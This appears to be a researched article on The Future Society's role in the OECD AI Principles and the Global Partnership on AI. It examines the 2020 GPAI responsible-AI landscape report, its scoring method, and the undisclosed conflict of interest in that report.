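One of The Future Society's three international priorities in 2026 is to build agreement on "red lines", limits that no developer or user of AI should cross. It helped organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 70 organizations and 200 prominent people signed the call, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The Future Society then ran an expert workshop in February 2026 on how to make such limits enforceable.

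It also wants countries to report AI incidents in a common format, share the information securely and warn each other early. If a faulty or misused system caused harm in one country, others using it could act before it harmed them too. Finally, it helps governments write rules for the most powerful AI systems. It works mainly with "middle powers", countries with some international influence but much less than the United States or China.

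## Work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The most consequential meeting in Dubai in February 2019 was probably the OECD's, not the roundtable. On 8 and 9 February, the OECD expert group (AIGO) finished its proposals for international principles on AI. The OECD developed these into principles that 42 countries had adopted by the end of May. The Future Society helped host the experts, and Miailhe was one of them, but there is no sign that the organization wrote any of the text.

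### The expert group and the OECD AI Principles

The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form the group in May 2018, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had more than 50 members, including two from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The two worked alongside representatives of 20 governments and people from business, labor, civil society and science, according to the center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019). The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD. It met in Paris once more and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before its fourth and last meeting in Dubai.

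The Dubai schedule allowed eleven hours over two days. Juárez Mojica, who attended, reported that the experts went through the whole draft and approved it in general terms. He also helped lead a subgroup that had to write a definition of AI that was technically sound, clear to people outside the field and flexible enough to still apply as technology changed. These aims conflict, because a definition that lists current techniques is precise but soon out of date, while one that covers any software that "acts intelligently" is easy to understand but hard to apply. The subgroup produced a proposed definition and a set of explanatory diagrams for an annex. The OECD later published the group's description of an AI system, along with a framework for the stages of its lifecycle.

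OECD staff reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles that ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The 42 countries that adopted them were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The UAE, where the experts had finished their work, was not among them.

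The five principles say that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, and be secure and safe, and that someone should be accountable for it. They come with five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build digital infrastructure, create supportive policies, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. The principles are not legally binding, but they were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 group of large economies soon drew on them. The OECD updated them in May 2024.

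### What The Future Society contributed

Like every other member, Miailhe could comment on the drafts. No known document shows which wording he proposed or whether the group accepted it.

The Future Society's part in hosting the meeting is clearer. The World Government Summit listed the "Last meeting of AIGO" on its program, and the roundtable's organizers made time for it before their own event, so experts could attend both in one trip. But the OECD had its own reasons to be in Dubai that week, since its secretary-general, José Ángel Gurría, was speaking at the summit.

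The experts approved their draft on Saturday 9 February 2019, and that year's roundtable began the next morning, so its discussions could have affected only the OECD's later revisions. There is no evidence that they did. The 2018 roundtable was early enough to have influenced the draft, and its layered scheme put values above policies, as the OECD text does, but that arrangement is too common to show borrowing.

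The 2020 report that The Future Society wrote for GPAI gives other organizations more credit for the OECD principles than it gives the roundtable. Its entry for IEEE lists the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* as a source that the OECD used to create the principles, and its entry for a set of Japanese government guidelines calls them "the basis of the OECD recommendation". Both claims may have come from the bodies concerned, and both are probably too strong. Still, The Future Society made no such claim in its entry for the roundtable, though it had every reason to. Miailhe also sat on three committees of the IEEE project, so he may have influenced the principles indirectly, but that would be even harder to trace.

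The Future Society later wrote a report for the OECD on the AI value chain, the steps and suppliers that lead from computer chips and data to a finished product. The report is firmer evidence of a working relationship, since the OECD wanted the organization's analysis as well as its director's comments. It came too late to influence the OECD's 2019 AI principles.

### The proposed international panel

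The Future Society already supported an international panel on AI, having recommended one in its civic debate report. The model for the panel is the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and reports what scientists know about the climate and how sure they are.

In *AI & Global Governance*, a December article for the United Nations University, Miailhe (2018) argued that AI resembled climate change in its complexity and uncertainty, so governments needed an agreed base of facts before they could agree on rules. He also noted that critics had found the IPCC imprecise about degrees of certainty and insensitive to political and cultural differences. A panel on AI, he wrote, would have to be more open to civil society "without imploding" and carefully screen material from outside scientific journals, because some writing on AI was fear-mongering.

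Miailhe's article supported a plan that two governments had already made public. He wrote that President Emmanuel Macron of France had proposed the panel in March 2018, and that Canada and France had announced plans for it at the start of December. The civic debate's report also came after Macron's proposal, by about six months. But the debate had opened by October 2017, and two French public bodies were among its partners. Either the debate or the proposal could therefore have influenced the other, though no known document shows that this happened.

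The panel was one of fourteen topics at the 2019 roundtable, under the title "IP AI: International Cooperation on the Global Governance of AI". In the 2020 report, The Future Society described the subject as "the design of GPAI". GPAI launched in June 2020, sixteen months after the roundtable, so the later description makes the discussion sound closer to the governments' negotiations than the original title does. The evidence shows only that some of the same people were discussing the same idea while France and Canada were working on it.

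GPAI also differed from the panel Miailhe had described. Canada and France launched it with twelve other countries and the European Union. Its experts were to run practical projects and share analysis in four working groups on responsible AI, data, the future of work, and innovation. Regularly assessing the science was not its main job. The UN has since created a body closer to the IPCC model, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*, the panel has 40 experts and is meant to give countries evidence-based analysis.

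### Eight weeks to survey the field

GPAI's working group on responsible AI had 30 members and two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who headed Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and Raja Chatila, who directed a laboratory on human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University. Before choosing projects, the group wanted to know what others were already doing, so it issued a public call for a consultant in September 2020. It received nine proposals. A steering committee of nine volunteers picked The Future Society on 28 September, after two rounds of evaluation, according to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). The Future Society submitted its report on 23 November.

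Niki Iliadis managed the project and Miailhe directed the research. Nicolas Moës, Sacha Alanoca and Delfina Belli were the analysts, with Caroline Galvan, Suzanne Bays and Sarah Cairns-Smith as advisers.

The team began by cataloguing 214 initiatives, including laws, guidelines, software tools and conferences. It drew on published inventories, The Future Society's earlier work, new research and suggestions from the working group. More than 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America, and three (1.4%) came from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China accounted for 19, of which 14 applied AI to social problems. Most of the ethical codes and governance tools came from richer countries.

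The team then cut the catalogue to a shortlist in three steps:

1. **First scoring.** Each initiative received up to 5 points for its potential to contribute to GPAI's goals and up to 5 for diversity and inclusiveness. The team dropped those with fewer than 7 points out of 10, which left 64.
2. **Fuller scoring.** The team researched these 64 in more depth and scored them again on the same two criteria. It added one for effectiveness, including fit with the OECD AI Principles and the UN's development goals, and another for maturity and potential for wider use. Those with more than 15 points out of 20 went through, leaving 35.
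3. **Removing overlaps.** The team compared each initiative with those that had scored higher and removed it if it was too similar. That left 30.

According to a footnote, the catalogue held only 207 initiatives when the scoring took place on 22 October, so the team probably never scored the last seven. A bigger problem is that the first step removed about 70% of the catalogue on limited information, and may have excluded some good initiatives. Among the 64 initiatives that received both scores, the correlation between the two was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The team took this as support for its first scores, but it is a fairly weak result, especially as the two rounds shared half their criteria. The correlation would probably have been higher if the low scorers had also gone through to the second round.

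Most initiatives were too new to have had measurable effects, so the team judged them mainly by their resources and activities, such as the mix of people involved and the countries covered. An international conference with a varied guest list could therefore do well even if no government ever used its conclusions, which helps explain how the Dubai roundtable reached the final 30.

The team's main criticism was that most initiatives tried to do too much and had no clear way to measure progress. It also found that many overlapped and many had failed to consult the people they were meant to help. The nine recommendations were intended to address these faults. The table shows how the working group responded that November.

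| The Future Society's recommendation | Response of the working group |
|---|---|
| A regular process for choosing the most pressing global problems | Not among its stated priorities |
| Committees on social media, education, drug discovery, and climate and biodiversity | Agreed to set up all four, with biodiversity dropped from the climate committee's title |
| Common definitions and measurements of responsible AI | Not among its stated priorities |
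| A shared method for assessing the impact of AI | Possible work for the governance committee |
| A committee on how to govern AI | Agreed to set it up |
| Better coordination between initiatives | Planned to coordinate with the OECD's experts |
| Help for policymakers in learning to govern AI | Not among its stated priorities |
| Good practices on diversity and inclusion | Accepted for the medium and long term |
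| Partnerships to hear from marginalized groups and the Global South | Accepted, through bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO |

The committees were the quickest result, but The Future Society was only partly responsible for them. Bengio and Chatila raised the possibility of new committees on 5 October, at the meeting where the consultants first presented their plan of work. The Future Society presented its first draft three weeks later. In the final text, it wrote that the working group had "identified" the four committee topics "as initial priorities". It mainly developed the co-chairs' idea and gave it a rationale.

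### The conflict of interest

Two of the 30 initiatives that The Future Society shortlisted were its own: the roundtable and Project AIMS, which used AI to analyze companies' statements about slavery in their supply chains. The entry for Project AIMS lists The Future Society as one of four organizations responsible. The roundtable's entry mentions it only as "TFS", in a list of "key institutes" with the OECD and UNESCO, so a reader new to the subject would not learn that The Future Society had organized the event it was assessing.

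The GPAI report contains no statement about conflicts of interest. It acknowledges some limitations, including the tight deadline and the regions and languages the authors knew best, but not their ties to projects they had scored. In the foreword, Bengio and Chatila wrote that The Future Society "acted independently from the working group". This refers to independence from the client, not from the projects being scored.

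The process had safeguards. The Future Society won the work in open competition, the steering committee met with it four times to review the research, and working-group members could question the findings in three feedback sessions. The working documents received more than 400 comments. But there is no record that anyone outside Miailhe's team scored the roundtable or AIMS, or that he stepped aside when the team scored them. The team also sent each shortlisted initiative a questionnaire about its methods and challenges, and the people best placed to answer for the roundtable were probably at The Future Society.

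At least six other shortlisted initiatives also had ties to the reviewers, as they came from organizations with a member or observer in the working group: IBM, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the University of Montreal, AI Commons, the OECD and UNESCO. IBM's Francesca Rossi, who had attended the 2018 roundtable, was on the steering committee. It would have been hard to find a panel of experts with no ties in such a small field. Each entry could still have stated the ties, and someone else could have scored the authors' own projects.

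The harm was probably small, since none of the nine recommendations relied on the roundtable as a model or proposed funding it. The Future Society gained mainly prestige, from a document with GPAI's name on it. The report does not include the scores for individual initiatives, so outsiders cannot check whether the roundtable deserved its place.

By 2022 Miailhe was leading GPAI's climate project with Chatila and Lee Tiedrich, according to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022). This raises a separate concern, because The Future Society, as a consultant, had recommended a climate committee, and its head later helped lead the resulting work alongside a co-chair of the group that had hired it. The concern is smaller because the co-chairs had raised the idea of committees before they saw any recommendations. It is not known whether Miailhe was paid. The working group listed him as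 an observer, not as one of its 64 experts.

### The pandemic study

While writing the main report, The Future Society was working on a second one, for GPAI's subgroup on AI and pandemics. The subgroup chose it from five proposals on 5 October 2020, and both reports were due on the same day in November. This was a heavy load for a small organization and may be one reason the main report complains of a tight deadline.

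The task was to catalogue AI tools for fighting Covid-19, assess the most promising and recommend what GPAI should do. The Future Society found that successful projects tended to share their data and code and to bring together people from different fields. Others struggled with poor data, public distrust or privacy rules that varied by country. In Mexico, for example, the developers of a tool for diagnosing Covid-19 from medical images could not convince local hospitals that it would reduce doctors' workload.

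The Future Society, working as a consultant, made four main recommendations: a global framework for governing health data, a central website for pandemic research, efforts to win public acceptance of AI tools and vaccines, and task forces for urgent problems. The subgroup then surveyed its 21 members on these and 17 more detailed proposals, and 13 replied. The subgroup gave priority to the data framework, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief.

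GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020) lists Cyrus Hodes of the AI Initiative as an observer of the subgroup. The Future Society paid him as a director that year. Because he was not a full member, he could not have been on the committee of eight members that chose the consultant, and he may have joined the subgroup after the choice. The report does not mention his connection to The Future Society.

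### From committees to projects, and GPAI today

By November 2022 the working group had four main projects. Three had grown out of the committees on climate, social media and drug discovery. The fourth continued the pandemic work and was updating the catalogue commissioned in 2020. The committees on education and governance had no project of their own among the four.

The climate project best illustrates what the recommendations led to. In 2021 its members published advice for governments on using AI in climate policy. They then worked with the OECD on ways to measure AI's effect on the environment. They separated direct effects, such as the electricity and water that data centers use, from the indirect effects of what people do with AI. For example, an AI system that balances supply and demand on a power grid might save more energy than it uses, while one that encourages people to buy more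 might add to environmental damage. The project also began guides to help the energy, transport, farming and heavy-industry sectors use AI to cut emissions, and expanded to biodiversity, which The Future Society had included in its original recommendation.

The other projects were at a similar stage. The social media group was looking for ways for governments to work with companies to study the effects of their recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. The drug discovery group was preparing advice on open research into new medicines. GPAI described 2023 as the year for partnerships and practical use, so two years after the recommendations, most of the results were still reports and plans.

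GPAI began as a Franco-Canadian plan for an independent panel and was still separate from the OECD in 2022. In 2024 the two combined their work on AI in a single partnership within the OECD, under the GPAI name. The principles that the experts discussed in Dubai are the partnership's common standard.

The Future Society's main report is now on the OECD's AI website as *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem*. It is dated 18 May 2025, although the text is from 2020. It carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. The OECD has not added a note about the authors' part in the roundtable.
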